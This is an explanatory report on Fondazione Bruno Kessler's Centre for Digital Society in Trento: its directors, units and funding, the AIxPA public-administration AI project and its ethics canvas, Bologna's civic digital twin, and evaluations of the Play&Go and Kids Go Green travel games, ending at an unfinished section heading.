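# Fondazione Bruno Kessler's Centre for Digital Society and its research on AI and society

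## What is the Centre for Digital Society, and who runs it?

The Centre for Digital Society (DigiS) is a research centre in Trento, in northern Italy. It belongs to Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation whose other fields include photonics, renewable energy and religious studies. DigiS staff study how digital technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), affects citizens and public institutions, and they build software with public administrations. The centre had about 75 researchers in 2024.

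FBK is legally a private, non-profit foundation, but it has close ties to the regional government, the Autonomous Province of Trento (the Province). A provincial law of August 2005 provided for the foundation (Provincia autonoma di Trento, 2006), and FBK came into being on 24 November 2006, according to a later resolution of the Provincia autonoma di Trento. Under FBK's statute, the *Statuto Fondazione Bruno Kessler*, the Province appoints six of the nine board members, including the president. The opposition in the provincial council chooses one of those six, and FBK's staff elect another. No member represents the body that appointed them. The board appoints the heads of the research centres. FBK had more than 643 researchers and 200 PhD students in May 2026, according to FBK Magazine's *Fondazione Bruno Kessler relaunches AI* (2026).

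### Origins and directors

Until the end of 2020, FBK ran its computing research through a single Centre for Information and Communication Technology. Marco Pistore, a computer scientist, led a research line on smart cities there in 2018, and from January 2019 he led one already called "Digital Society". According to his CV (Pistore, 2024, *Marco Pistore*), that line had 12 research units, a development lab and a project management team, with more than 100 people in all.

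In 2020 FBK decided to replace its computing centre with several smaller ones, each for a field of application, and advertised internationally for directors. The notice, *FBK Research is looking for 5 Directors for its new research centers*, on the European Commission's CORDIS research portal, described the digital society centre's task as developing and testing platforms for "smart cities and communities". The board chose Pistore on 2 October 2020, from 97 applicants for all the posts, according to FBK Magazine's *FBK has chosen who will lead the new Research Centers* (2020). Six new centres opened on 1 January 2021, according to FBK Magazine's *A new organization for the Bruno Kessler Foundation* (2020). DigiS was therefore largely an existing group that became a centre under the same head.

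Pistore directed the centre from 2021 to 2024, according to the dates in FBK Magazine's *Marco Pistore*. FBK advertised for his successor twice, first in October 2023, together with the directorship of a new Center for Augmented Intelligence (FBK Magazine, *The Calls for the Selection of the Directors*, 2023), and again in June 2024. The board appointed Michela Milano on 9 October 2024 (FBK Magazine, *Michela Milano appointed Director of the Center for Digital Society at FBK*, 2024). Under the June 2024 call, the director serves a three-year term, renewable once, and may hold outside posts that create no conflict of interest. Milano's first term should therefore run until about autumn 2027. Pistore stayed on as head of one of the centre's units.

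### Michela Milano's research

Milano is a full professor of computer science at the University of Bologna, where she directs ALMA-AI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. FBK Magazine's *Michela Milano* reports that she has kept both posts. She works on decision support, software that helps people choose among options too numerous to compare by hand. Her systems combine reasoning, learning and optimisation to produce descriptive, predictive and prescriptive models, according to FBK Magazine's appointment notice.

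Suppose a province can afford ten charging stations for electric cars and has fifty possible sites. A descriptive model shows where people drive and park today. A predictive model estimates how many drivers would use a station at a given site. A prescriptive model recommends which ten sites to choose. Choosing the sites is hard because there are more than ten billion possible sets of ten, and the ten busiest sites may not be the best set, since stations next to each other would share drivers.

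Milano made much of her career in constraint programming, the branch of AI that deals with such problems by stating the rules a solution must obey, such as a spending limit or a minimum distance between stations. A solver uses each rule to discard many combinations at once. It still needs a way to score the remaining combinations, and there is seldom a formula for human behaviour, but a neural network trained on past data can provide an estimate. In 2016, Google gave Milano a research award for work on building deep neural networks into combinatorial models of this kind.

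Milano edited the journal *Constraints* and is now editor-in-chief of *ACM Computing Surveys*. She has been vice-president of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence and sat on the expert groups that the Italian government appointed for its national AI strategy in 2019 and 2022. Her specialism also fits DigiS's existing work. Pistore's unit builds digital twins, which are computer models of real systems. Researchers feed a twin data from the real system and use it to simulate the effect of a decision, while methods like Milano's search for the best among very many possible decisions.

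### How the aims have changed

The centre's stated purpose has changed considerably since 2020, when it focused on smart-city platforms. An older page on FBK's main website, *Digital Society*, lists three research domains: "integrative AI", intelligence "at the edge" and socio-technical systems. Edge AI means running an AI model on the device that collects the data, such as a camera or a sensor, so the data need not travel to a distant server. A socio-technical system is a set of people, institutions and technology that researchers study together because each changes how the others behave. In city traffic, for example, drivers respond to a navigation app, the app responds to the drivers, and the council responds to both.

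By 2024 the list was down to two areas, according to FBK's profile *Center for Digital Society* from that year: modelling socio-technical systems to predict how they will change, and studying new media and digital tools for education and information. The overall aim was to use digital technology to help bring about positive social change.

As of July 2026, the centre's website gives prominence to two ideas that the 2024 profile does not mention. One is the digital commons, meaning data, software or platforms that a community shares and governs together, as volunteers do with Wikipedia. FBK's *Digital Society*, the site's main page, includes the governance of digital technologies as commons in the centre's basic task. It applies the idea mainly to local government, where the centre offers to help communities and public bodies co-design shared data and AI systems. Co-design means designing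 a service with the people who will use it or be affected by it. In co-production, citizens and public bodies also deliver the service together.

The other is digital ethics, which FBK now calls "a cross-cutting core" of the research agenda. Researchers are to make sure that what the centre develops respects fundamental rights, legal standards and democratic values. They are also to build tools that check whether AI systems comply with the rules, above all the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. FBK gives a reason for ethical oversight in each field. For example, systems that motivate people need it because they are designed to influence behaviour.

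It is less certain how much the centre's work has changed along with its stated agenda. The compliance work has started, with Milano leading the launch of an "AI compliance mission" at FBK in April 2025. But none of the centre's research units has digital ethics as its main subject. The seven units of 2026 match the seven groups that FBK named in its June 2024 call for a director, before Milano arrived, so the new agenda has so far given existing groups a different task.

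### The units and what they make

DigiS has seven research units and two support units. The table shows FBK's July 2026 list of them, with one product from each. The number after a product is its technology readiness level (TRL), where FBK gives one.

| Unit | Head | Subject | One product (TRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Human Behavior Lab (CHuB) | Riccardo Gallotti | Statistical models of individual and collective behaviour | Social Media Listening Platform, for monitoring online content, with Digital Humanities (6–7) |
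| Digital Commons Lab (DCL) | Maurizio Napolitano | Digital commons that use open data | AI Ethics Canvas, a set of questions for teams planning a public AI service |
| Digital Humanities (DH) | Sara Tonelli | Extracting information from non-standard, multilingual text | Social Media Listening Platform, with CHuB (6–7) |
| Energy Efficient Embedded Digital Architectures (E3DA) | Elisabetta Farella | Low-energy connected devices with AI inside | tinyCLAP, a very small classifier of sounds (4) |
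| Motivational Digital Systems (MoDiS) | Annapaola Marconi | AI for motivation and behaviour change | Play&Go, for sustainable-travel campaigns (8–9) |
| Modeling and Simulation of Socio-Technical Systems (MoST) | Marco Pistore | Simulation of cities, rural areas and organisations | Civic Digital Twin (6) |
| Remote Sensing for Digital Earth (RSDE) | Francesca Bovolo | Monitoring the Earth with remote sensing and AI | Change Detection Tool, for environmental change and disaster damage (5) |
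| Digital Society Laboratory (support) | Raman Kazhamiakin | Platforms and tools for the other units | AI Platform, open-source software for building AI applications (6–7) |
| Project Management Group (support) | Matteo Gerosa | Finding money for projects and running them | The centre's project portfolio |

Gallotti's unit works in computational social science, which uses large datasets, statistical models and simulation to study social behaviour. It studies, among other subjects, the persuasive power of large language models, AI systems such as GPT-4 that learn from text and can write and converse. Marconi's unit specialises in gamification, the use of points, challenges and other game elements to motivate behaviour outside games. As well as Play&Go, it makes Kids Go Green, a travel programme for schools. According to FBK Magazine's *#digitalsociety*, the Digital Commons Lab drew up its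 ethics canvas for AIxPA, the Province's project on AI in public administration.

The TRL scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to 9, where a system has been proven in real use. The tinyCLAP model, which recognises sounds on devices with little memory or power, is at level 4, which means it works in the laboratory but has not yet been shown to work where people would install it. Play&Go, at 8 to 9, is a finished system that the public can use. FBK gives levels for 13 tools, and only Play&Go and Kids Go Green are above 7. Nearly half of the 13 come from Farella's unit, and those are all at levels 4 to 6.

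FBK assigned these technology readiness levels itself, and they measure how finished a technology is. A travel app can reach level 9 because it runs reliably for thousands of people, whether or not it leads any of them to drive less. Finding out whether it does would require a study of its users.

### The units that left

In an older description on the Project Management Group's website, FBK gives DigiS 13 research units and more than 100 people, compared with seven units and about 75 people in the 2024 call. Most of the difference comes from the creation of the Center for Augmented Intelligence, which studies AI that strengthens human abilities and works alongside people. FBK planned to bring together about 80 researchers there from its existing groups, including those in human-computer interaction, dialogue technology and "cooperative and social AI".

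Three of the groups that moved are relevant to the centre's record on citizens and misinformation. Massimo Zancanaro's Intelligent Interfaces and Interaction unit (i3) studies how people use and benefit from technology. Bruno Lepri's Mobile and Social Computing Lab (MobS) models human behaviour from data such as mobile phone records and card payments. Marco Guerini's Language and Dialogue Technologies unit develops AI that helps people answer hate speech and fake news online. FBK's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a list of its AI researchers, shows all three in DigiS in November 2021. FBK's *Organization* now lists them under the Center for Augmented Intelligence. Luciano Serafini's Data and Knowledge Management unit made the same move.

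The transfer probably took place in 2024. The University of Trento's *Artificial intelligence, Trentino unit of Ellis started* (2023) placed MobS in DigiS in September 2023, and so did *Bruno Lepri* (Lepri, 2024), a CV posted in June 2024. However, FBK's call for a director that same month omitted all four units. Lepri gave the size of MobS as 15 to 20 people, so the departure of four units could explain the whole fall in numbers without any staff cuts.

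Credit for the research is harder to divide than the staff. The centre's record includes the three groups' publications only up to the transfer, although the two centres still work together. In October 2025, for instance, FBK presented a study of human cooperation by Lepri and Laura Ferrarotti of MobS with Gallotti and Lucila Alvarez-Zuzek of CHuB. The DigiS project list, FBK's *Research Projects*, also includes TANGO, a European project on joint human and machine decisions. Lepri says MobS is the only FBK group in TANGO.

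FBK plans another reorganisation for 2027, when it will split its Center for Digital Industry in two. That plan leaves DigiS as it is.

### Who pays

The public figures on core funding cover FBK as a whole. The Province has agreed to give the foundation more than €130 million for 2025 to 2028, including €33 million for 2025, according to *FBK, approvati il nuovo accordo di programma 2025-2028*, a report in the local news outlet La Busa. FBK's yearly budget is above €100 million, and more than 60 per cent of it comes from outside sources, including Italy's recovery plan (PNRR), a temporary programme that the European Union largely finances. Under the statute, each centre manages the budget that FBK assigns to it.

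DigiS adds to its share by winning projects. In February 2021, a month after the centre opened, FBK announced seven new European projects on digital society, worth almost €3 million to the foundation, in fields such as urban security, cyberbullying and digital public services. AIxPA has a budget of €5 million from a national fund that complements the PNRR, according to Pistore's CV. Companies contribute smaller sums. Lepri lists two projects with the Italian software group Dedagroup, worth €250,000 and €350,000, which ran between 2021 and 2023. The totals given for European projects usually cover every partner. ELIAS, a network on AI and sustainability, has €11 million, which FBK shares with more than twenty other institutions.

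The Province funds about a third of FBK's budget, appoints most of the board that chose Milano, and is the first public partner FBK lists for DigiS. When the centre and the Province report that a tool they built together works well, they are evaluating their own work.

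## How does the centre help public administrations use AI?

The centre's main AI project with the Province has been AIxPA (Artificial Intelligence for Public Administration), which ran from June 2023 to October 2025. The Province led the project, and its departments helped design and test the applications. FBK directed the scientific and technical work, and private companies were to produce and maintain the finished software.

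Public bodies often adopt AI one task at a time. One office gets a chatbot and another a program that sorts documents, each with its own data, supplier and maintenance costs. In *Progetto AIxPA*, the project's own presentation, the Provincia Autonoma di Trento blames this fragmented adoption for high running costs and for how little AI has changed the way administrations work. An outside study of 21 Italian administrations, Fantoni and Rallo's *Intelligenza artificiale nel settore pubblico* (2026), supports that diagnosis. It found that several had separately built tools that do much the same thing, particularly chatbots that give information. AIxPA's answer was a common set of tools for many applications, focused on helping officials make decisions.

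### The platform and the toolbox

The AIxPA platform is software for building and running AI applications. The Province illustrates it with a system that predicts how full car parks will be. A developer explores the parking data, sets up a process that regularly collects and checks new data, and trains a model on the results. The developer then makes the predictions available to other programs and builds a dashboard for officials. Nearly every AI project includes these steps, so the platform automates much of the routine work and monitors the running model. An office that later wanted to predict crowding on buses would need new data and a new model, but could reuse most of the rest.

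The AI Toolbox adds ready-made software libraries, datasets and templates, as well as some finished products. The Province lists nine reusable tools and methods, including a chatbot specialised in the Italian of public administration, a document classifier and a program that downloads satellite images automatically. According to FBK's *AIxPA* project website, the code is free on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, so any administration may copy and modify it. It would still have to pay for servers and for people who can run the software.

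To choose the applications, the team collected 133 questionnaire responses and held two rounds of focus groups in five provincial departments, with 47 and 43 participants. Officials hoped for faster work and better decisions, but worried about AI they could not explain, loss of control, privacy and the displacement of workers. Many found the tools too complex for their skills. The team then picked three use cases that mattered to the Province, fitted FBK's expertise and had data available. These cases are a favourable test of the platform, because an ordinary office may have neither the expertise nor the data.

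### From visitor data to a decision about parking

One use case deals with overtourism, which occurs when a place receives more visitors than it can take without harm to its environment, its community or the visitors' own experience. The team worked with the Province's tourism department, the agency Trentino Marketing and the local tourist board to build a model of Molveno, a lakeside village in Trentino.

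In initial workshops, these experts chose the decisions that the tool should support and then six indicators, including the flow of people in and out, the number of people per square kilometre and the ratio of visitors to residents. The toolbox includes a program that analyses people's movements from mobile phone data. The team then modelled the village as a set of connected subsystems, such as parking, each of which limits how many visitors the village can take. The dashboard compares the number of people in Molveno on each day of summer 2023 with the number that is sustainable according to the model. It also shows the critical limit, which is parking in the Province's demonstration.

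A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the model must cover the whole system. Suppose Molveno has 1,000 parking spaces and each car brings three people, so parking limits the village to 3,000 visitors when everybody drives. The restaurants can serve 3,500 and the beach can hold 5,000. If a shuttle bus carried a quarter of all visitors, parking would be enough for 4,000 people, but the restaurants would limit the village to 3,500. The bus would therefore add room for 500 visitors, half of what the parking figures alone suggest. An official considering the bus must still decide whether that is worth the cost, or whether the village would rather have fewer visitors.

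The Province demonstrates the dashboard in its presentation but reports no decision that officials made using it. A real test would compare the predicted effect of a measure, such as the shuttle bus, with what happened after the village introduced it.

### Storm damage and family policy

Another use case is finding damage from extreme weather by comparing satellite images of the same place over time. It covers floods, slow and deep landslides, and forests felled by wind. For floods, the team studied three episodes in Trentino, including the storm Vaia of October 2018, by combining radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites with optical images from Sentinel-2. For Vaia it used 30 radar images and only four optical ones. Radar works through cloud, so it is especially useful during a storm. Maps of permanent lakes and rivers help distinguish floodwater from ordinary water, while data on buildings,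 roads and population show where a flood matters most. Civil protection staff could use the result for routine monitoring or in an emergency. The Province gives no error rate in its presentation, so officials cannot tell from it how many flooded areas the system would miss.

The family policy case concerns two provincial schemes, Family Audit and Family Plan, through which employers and local councils adopt measures to help people combine work and family life. Digital assistants are meant to analyse needs, propose measures and assess their effects. This case seems to have been the least advanced, as the AI unit of the Provincia Autonoma di Trento listed only the tourism and land cases among the project's results in a 2025 presentation.

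### What AIxPA achieved and what remained

AIxPA was one of four parts of the Flagship Project, a programme to digitise the Province's administration. The national government and the Province agreed on the programme and its €20 million in funding in the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *Protocollo di intesa* (2022). Of that sum, €5 million went to AIxPA. FBK's *AIxPA* (2025) describes the closing event on 6 November 2025, where officials presented the results of all four parts together. The table lists the results of each part separately.

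| Part of the Flagship Project | Main results announced |
|---|---|
| AI (AIxPA) | The platform, three use cases, the AI Toolbox, ethics guidelines and a laboratory for training and joint experiments |
| Cloud systems | New or updated provincial systems, including a procurement platform with more than 380 public bodies and 8,000 companies |
| Services for citizens and businesses | 65 new online services, a complete catalogue of provincial services, a chatbot and a new personal area for users |
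| Digital skills | Training and mentoring for more than 700 public employees |

The most easily counted successes, such as the 65 services, therefore belong to other parts of the programme. The Province's press office, which wrote the announcement, called AIxPA's three use cases "already validated" but gave no measure of how well they worked. The project also won a prize in May 2025 at ForumPA, an Italian public administration conference. The prize is a sign of outside interest, but the jury awarded it five months before the project ended.

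It is unclear how much of AIxPA the Province has kept in use. Its AI unit planned to oversee a migration of the platform and look for places to reuse it. According to Fantoni and Rallo, the platform ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the Province was still considering whether to rely on AIxPA for training models and managing data. They spoke with the Province in June 2025 and accepted updates from administrations until spring 2026. They could not independently check what administrations told them and did not test the platform. Still, their study suggests that AIxPA had not yet become the Province's normal way of building AI.

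Meanwhile, the Province was adopting commercial AI for everyday work. It was giving employees access to Google's Gemini once they had completed a course, and it had two chatbots based on OpenAI models, one for its website and one for applicants to its job competitions. These tools do not directly replace AIxPA, which concentrated on harder decisions. But the two chatbots show that the Province still found single-purpose tools attractive, even though it had led AIxPA.

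### The AI Ethics Canvas

AIxPA also produced the AI Ethics Canvas, a set of worksheets for teams to fill in at the start of development. Riccardo Nanni, a political scientist, and four colleagues at the centre created it after meetings with provincial officials. The first version, Provincia Autonoma di Trento and FBK's *Canvas AI Ethics* (2024), opens with the question "Do you need AI to achieve the objective?" The question is useful because a simpler program is often cheaper and easier to explain. INPS, Italy's social security institute, has required a similar check before every AI project since February 2025, and Fantoni and Rallo suggest that other administrations do the same.

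The canvas has five sections:

- Data covers what the team collects, on what legal basis, and how it will reduce bias and protect privacy.
- Algorithms covers what the system does, how the team trains it and whether people can interpret its results.
- Methods of analysis covers whether officials can judge the output and who is responsible if something goes wrong.
- Socio-cultural elements covers how the administration will explain the system and its use of data to the public.
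- Functional requirements turns the earlier answers into a list of features that the system must have.

Colours and shapes show who should answer each question. The AI scientist researches and develops AI systems. The AI engineer trains, installs and maintains them, and the AI user uses them in everyday work. All three answer some questions together. A moderator runs the session, and the team brings in another specialist when nobody can answer.

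The algorithms section also includes a question about the system's risk class under the AI Act. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk and sets strict duties for high-risk ones. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Minimal-risk systems have almost no special duties.

The following example uses AIxPA's family policy case with invented answers. A council wants an assistant that suggests measures for its family plan, such as longer nursery hours. If it only needs a list of what other councils have done, a searchable table is enough and the team can stop at the opening question. But if it wants to match hundreds of documents with needs that residents describe in their own words, AI may be worth using. When considering data, the team notices that its online survey reached few recent immigrants, so it adds interviews.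 It also realises that in a small village "a single father of four" may identify one man even without his name.

Under "algorithms", the engineer records the assistant as a limited-risk chatbot. Under "methods of analysis", the official admits that she could not tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and the team plans training and names a person responsible for discrimination complaints. The team then writes a plain-language notice for residents. Its final list of requirements includes a link from every suggestion to its source document. If the council later used the assistant to decide which families receive an essential benefit, the team would have to start again, because the AI Act lists such systems as high-risk.

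The canvas records a team's answers but does not test the system. A team can tick "no" beside gender bias without measuring anything, or put a system in the wrong risk class. The canvas instructs teams to measure bias in their data but provides no software for doing so. It ends by referring users to ALTAI, a European checklist for trustworthy AI, which also relies on self-assessment. FBK's *A guide for ethical AI adoption in public administrations* (2025) says the canvas has "scientific validation" from a journal article, but the five people who wrote that article also made the canvas. The guide also describes the canvas as still undergoing development and validation. Judging the canvas would require evidence on whether teams that use it build fairer or safer services than teams that do not.

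### Bologna's Civic Digital Twin

The centre's largest project with a public administration outside Trentino is a digital twin of Bologna. The city leads the project and FBK coordinates the technical work, alongside the University of Bologna, the computing consortium Cineca and a local foundation, according to Cineca's *Bologna Digital Twin*. Comune di Bologna's *Gemello Digitale Bologna* (2026) puts the initial investment at €7 million. FBK's *GDB* lists about €5 million in European funding, of which FBK receives €756,000.

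Bologna's digital twin is "civic" because it models residents' behaviour as well as the buildings and infrastructure that many urban twins mainly represent, and because it is meant to involve residents in planning. *Smart cities and digital twin technology* (2026), a data.europa.eu presentation by Pistore and the city's innovation manager, Stefania Paolazzi, reports that the twin simulates the effects of traffic policies and that the team is extending it to heatwaves and to ways of making the historic centre more liveable.

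The traffic model reconstructs present traffic and emissions from the road network, traffic sensors, data on where trips begin and end, and commuting surveys. An official can then change a rule in the model, for example by charging cars to enter an area, and the model estimates how many drivers would pay, travel at another time or leave the car at home. *Evaluating Impacts of Traffic Regulations in Complex Mobility Systems Using Scenario-Based Simulations* (2026) applies this approach to Bologna and compares traffic and nitrogen oxide emissions under different rules. The results are simulated and depend on the model's assumptions about drivers.

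A policy that cuts traffic can still be unfair. Pistore's team therefore scores each part of the city on indexes of demographic, social and economic fragility, and uses "effort functions" to estimate how much extra time or money a policy would require from vulnerable groups. For example, if a commuter had to pay a charge of €100 a month, it would take 10 per cent of a monthly income of €1,000 but only 2.5 per cent of a monthly income of €4,000.

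Converting data between different sets of districts can also introduce unfairness. The team has to do this because social statistics cover one set and the traffic model uses another. For example, a traffic zone might combine a district of 9,000 residents, 10 per cent of whom are poor, with a district of 1,000, 50 per cent of whom are poor. A simple average puts poverty in the zone at 30 per cent, but weighting by population gives the correct figure of 14 per cent. With the wrong method, the city could send help to the wrong places.

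Robustness is a related problem. The forecasts depend on assumptions such as "behavioural rigidity", or how reluctant people are to change their habits. If a small change in that assumption changed a policy's predicted outcome from success to failure, the city would have little reason to trust the forecast.

The fairness work is less mature than the traffic model. The 2026 simulation study leaves effects on disadvantaged groups to future research, and the project's priorities for 2026 still included developing equity indicators and a test environment for AI Act compliance. GovInsider's *Civic digital twin* reported that the twin should launch in December 2026, after trials in neighbourhood workshops from about September. No one can compare its forecasts with the results of policies it helped shape until after the launch.

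### AI compliance and the dispute over simpler rules

Bologna's planned test environment belongs to a wider effort to turn legal duties into technical requirements. About 50 researchers attended the April 2025 launch of FBK's "AI Compliance Mission", according to FBK (2025). At four working tables, they discussed industry, public administration, health and general technical tools. The mission aims for compliance "by design", meaning that developers build in the requirements from the start. For fairness, for instance, researchers would measure a system's bias, correct it and measure again, which would supply the testing that the Ethics Canvas lacks.

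A workshop on 22 April 2026 drew more than 100 experts from across FBK, and about fifteen presented their work. Pistore spoke about fairness and robustness in urban twins, and Giulia Deppieri presented a co-design framework for compliance. Milano afterwards named three early results in FBK (2026): an agreement between FBK's cybersecurity centre and the company Synapsed.ai, talks with the small-business association Confartigianato about ethical guidelines, and a pollution-modelling project due to begin in October.

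Milano also argued there for simpler AI rules that burden companies less, so that more of them adopt AI and become more productive. She added that large American technology companies often prefer to pay predictable fines, for example over intellectual property, than to pay for full compliance. If so, the present system weighs most on smaller firms that cannot afford either. But her point about fines also supports stricter enforcement, since a company that ignores complicated rules because it can afford the fines may ignore simple ones for the same reason.

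The European Union has since moved some way towards simplification with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since 2 February 2025, and its general application date remained 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113 postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use, to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products are postponed to 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

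European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other civil-rights groups opposed the proposal, according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). The case against it is that a family whose benefit claim goes through a high-risk system must now wait 16 months longer than planned for the protection of the Act's requirements on data quality, risk management and human oversight, although a wrong refusal in the meantime does as much harm as one in 2028, when the requirements will apply.

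One argument for the delay is that the technical standards for compliance are not ready, so firms may spend heavily on measures that later prove unsuitable. The Omnibus also tightens some rules by adding new prohibitions, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Postponing a duty reduces protection only temporarily, unlike removing it. The tools that Milano wants could reduce the conflict by making the same safeguards cheaper to implement, but FBK has yet to show that they do.

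## How does it involve citizens in designing and using digital services?

From January 2021 to December 2023, FBK coordinated INTERLINK, a European project to help public bodies and citizens co-produce services. In co-produced childcare, for example, parents and local associations plan the service with the council and then help to run it. *Designing a Digital Environment to Support the Co-production of Public Services* (Not, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials who want to work this way often do not know where to start and have to work out the process afresh each time. To address this, the researchers designed a website called the Collaborative Environment, which guides a team from the first idea to running the service.

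### How INTERLINK worked

Suppose a city wants to open a repair workshop with its residents. An official describes the goal on the website, names the administrators and picks a template. The standard template has four phases (engage, design, deploy and sustain), each divided into tasks. In the first phase, the official lists the people with a stake in the workshop and invites them to join. In the design phase, the task of collecting ideas comes with a guide to running focus groups, which the team can copy and adapt. The last phase has business plan templates, which could help the city and the residents agree on who will pay for new tools in the third year. The project called its ready-made resources "Interlinkers" and eventually had more than 70 of them, from consent forms to survey software and a login system.

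The website offers several templates because citizens' share of power varies between projects. Three public bodies tested the website over four months, and each divided power differently.

| Pilot | Participants | Who holds power | What they worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Ministry of Economy and Finance | 68 | The ministry provides a framework that other bodies use | A prototype tool through which public bodies and their staff help write the ministry's strategic plan |
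| Latvia's Ministry of Environmental Protection and Regional Development | 100 | The government runs the service and asks for help to improve it | Clearer descriptions of services on the national government website |
| City of Zaragoza, Spain | 56 | The city, citizens and private groups share power equally | Activities and services at Etopia, a public centre for art and technology |

Only Zaragoza set out to test an equal partnership with citizens. In Latvia, participants could improve the explanation of a service but not the service itself. The Italian ministry planned its pilot for civil servants, other public bodies and service companies, so it was closer to consultation within government.

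### What the pilots found

Of the 224 participants, 88 filled in questionnaires. The main findings about the website's usefulness came from the 12 officials who coordinated the pilots. They answered 31 open questions in their teams and then compared their experiences in focus groups. They most valued the step-by-step guidance, the reusable materials and the shared archive of documents.

The Latvian team was unsure which template to choose and had trouble navigating the site. The Zaragoza team called the templates "too ambitious to be implemented in real cases", although officials could delete the steps they did not need. It was hard to persuade people to use a new platform alongside their usual tools, and much of the work happened in face-to-face meetings, which the site did not record. In response to some of these complaints, the developers added notifications, personal task lists and a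 way to copy an earlier project.

The evaluation shows what officials found convenient, but not whether citizens gained influence or whether a shared folder and a printed checklist would have worked as well, because no team ran a similar project without the website. Matteo Gerosa, the project coordinator, said in FBK's *New digital frontiers* (2024) that the pilots had rebuilt citizens' trust in public administrations. Supporting that claim would require measuring trust before and after the pilots, but Not and colleagues mainly studied how people used the website and what they thought of it.

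By the end of the project, INTERLINK had involved 420 users and more than 20 administrations, by FBK's count, and had completed seven co-production processes. According to the project's final summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, its basic software components may struggle against stronger competitors if sold separately, and versions already set up for one kind of service have better prospects. This fits with the pilots, where choosing and adapting a general template was one of the main difficulties.

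### How Play&Go rewards journeys

Play&Go involves citizens as users rather than designers. In this app's campaigns, players earn points for travelling by means other than driving alone. FBK created it in the European project STREETLIFE, and the cities of Rovereto and Trento both ran campaigns with it in 2016, according to FBK's *PLAY & GO*.

*Enhancing Sustainable Mobility Through Gamified Challenges* (2025), a study by Marconi's unit, explains how the app works. At the start of a trip, the player chooses a means of transport, such as walking, cycling, a bus, a train or a shared car, and switches on tracking. The app does not track people in the background, which protects their privacy but means that it misses trips when they forget to switch tracking on. It uses GPS to check that the trip was long enough and that the speed fits the chosen transport. It also checks journeys against public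 transport routes and timetables. Valid trips earn points for distance, with the highest rates for walking and cycling.

In the High School Challenge, classes compete as teams. A two-kilometre walk is worth 30 points divided by the number of students in the team, so a student in a team of six earns five points. If every member walks two kilometres, the team gets 30 points, whatever its size. Weekly challenges offer bonuses, such as 250 points if the class walks 180 kilometres in total. The software sets targets slightly above what the team has done before.

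### Did players travel differently?

In 2023, 362 people took part in two Play&Go campaigns in Ferrara, one for all citizens and one for high schools. They recorded 33,987 trips, according to *Promoting green mobility through gamified transportation campaigns* (Bassanelli, Gini and colleagues, 2024). In the citizens' campaign, 74 players completed questionnaires about their travel before and after, and reported significantly more sustainable habits at the end. But they were fewer than a third of that campaign's 258 participants, and people who liked the game were probably more likely to complete both questionnaires.

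The researchers also reported a saving of 34.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The app calculates this by comparing each trip with the same trip by car, so someone who has cycled to work for ten years adds to the total without changing how they travel.

In 2024, 500 students and teachers registered for the High School Challenge in Lecco, in northern Italy, and about 210 were active in an average week. They recorded more than 25,000 trips in 13 weeks. These records cannot show whether people changed their habits, because the app did not record how they travelled before the campaign or the trips they still made alone by car.

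The researchers again used questionnaires for that. Sixty people completed all three, and the researchers excluded 11 as statistical outliers. Each of the remaining 49 received a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more sustainable travel and less car use. The average score for trips to school was 2.75 both before and after the campaign, while the average for free-time trips rose from 2.20 to 2.39, a small but statistically significant improvement. The researchers suggest that the school score didn't change because many students already walked or took public transport, while others had no practical alternative to the car.

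Weekly challenges may have helped keep people playing. The 2023 campaign in Lecco had no challenges. Players in 2024, when there were challenges, had a 10 per cent lower risk of dropping out than those in 2023, after the researchers allowed for differences in how much people travelled. However, some of the 2024 players may have been enthusiasts from earlier years. Teams were also more active when a challenge set a walking distance than when it set a number of points.

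Neither the Ferrara nor the Lecco study had a control group without the game, and neither checked whether travel habits lasted after the campaign. A future study could test the game's effect and how long it lasts by randomly choosing which classes start first, comparing them with the classes still waiting, and surveying the first group again several months after its campaign ends.

### Kids Go Green and the walk to school

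Kids Go Green is for younger children, and its reward is a virtual journey they make together. Pupils record in class how they came to school, and a web platform adds up the kilometres they covered on foot, by bicycle, by school bus or in other sustainable ways. If 15 children each walk one kilometre, the class moves 15 kilometres along a route on an interactive map. At each stop the children learn about the place they have reached. Teachers design the routes as part of the curriculum, so they decide what the children will study. According to FBK, about 1,800 children in Trentino took part in 2022, with 58 routes and a combined 178,000 car-free kilometres.

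The best evidence on the game's effects comes from a 2021 test in three Swiss municipalities. Researchers from the Swiss university SUPSI, a local walking-to-school organisation and FBK compared the game with a "walking bus", in which adult volunteers lead a group of children to school on foot (Castri, Cellina and colleagues, 2021, *S2HOES*). One virtual route followed *Around the World in 80 Days* and was 47,075 kilometres long, or about 132 kilometres for each of the 356 children.

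The schools chose which tools to use. The table shows the share of parents who said their child travelled "frequently" or "very frequently" on foot or by car.

| Group | Parents surveyed twice | On foot, before → after | By car, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game and walking bus (primary) | 104 | 44% → 60% | 21% → 15% |
| Walking bus only (primary) | 60 | 54% → 37% | 30% → 20% |
| Game only (kindergarten) | 27 | 32% → 26% | 48% → 37% |

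Walking increased and car use fell by statistically significant amounts in the group with both the game and the walking bus, while the group with only the game showed no statistically significant change. The game-only group was very small and its children were younger, so these results do not establish that the game works only with a walking bus. The walking bus ran only once every two weeks, and fewer than a third of the pupils in the combined group joined it, so it cannot directly explain much of the increase in frequent walking. Either the two tools together encouraged children to walk on other days, or something else did, such as the warmer weather between January and May.

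The study gives some reason to combine the game with practical help. However, it cannot show how much of the change the tools caused, because every group had at least one of them, or how long the change lasted, because the final survey came at the end of the programme.

### Do rewards wear off, or steer people too much?

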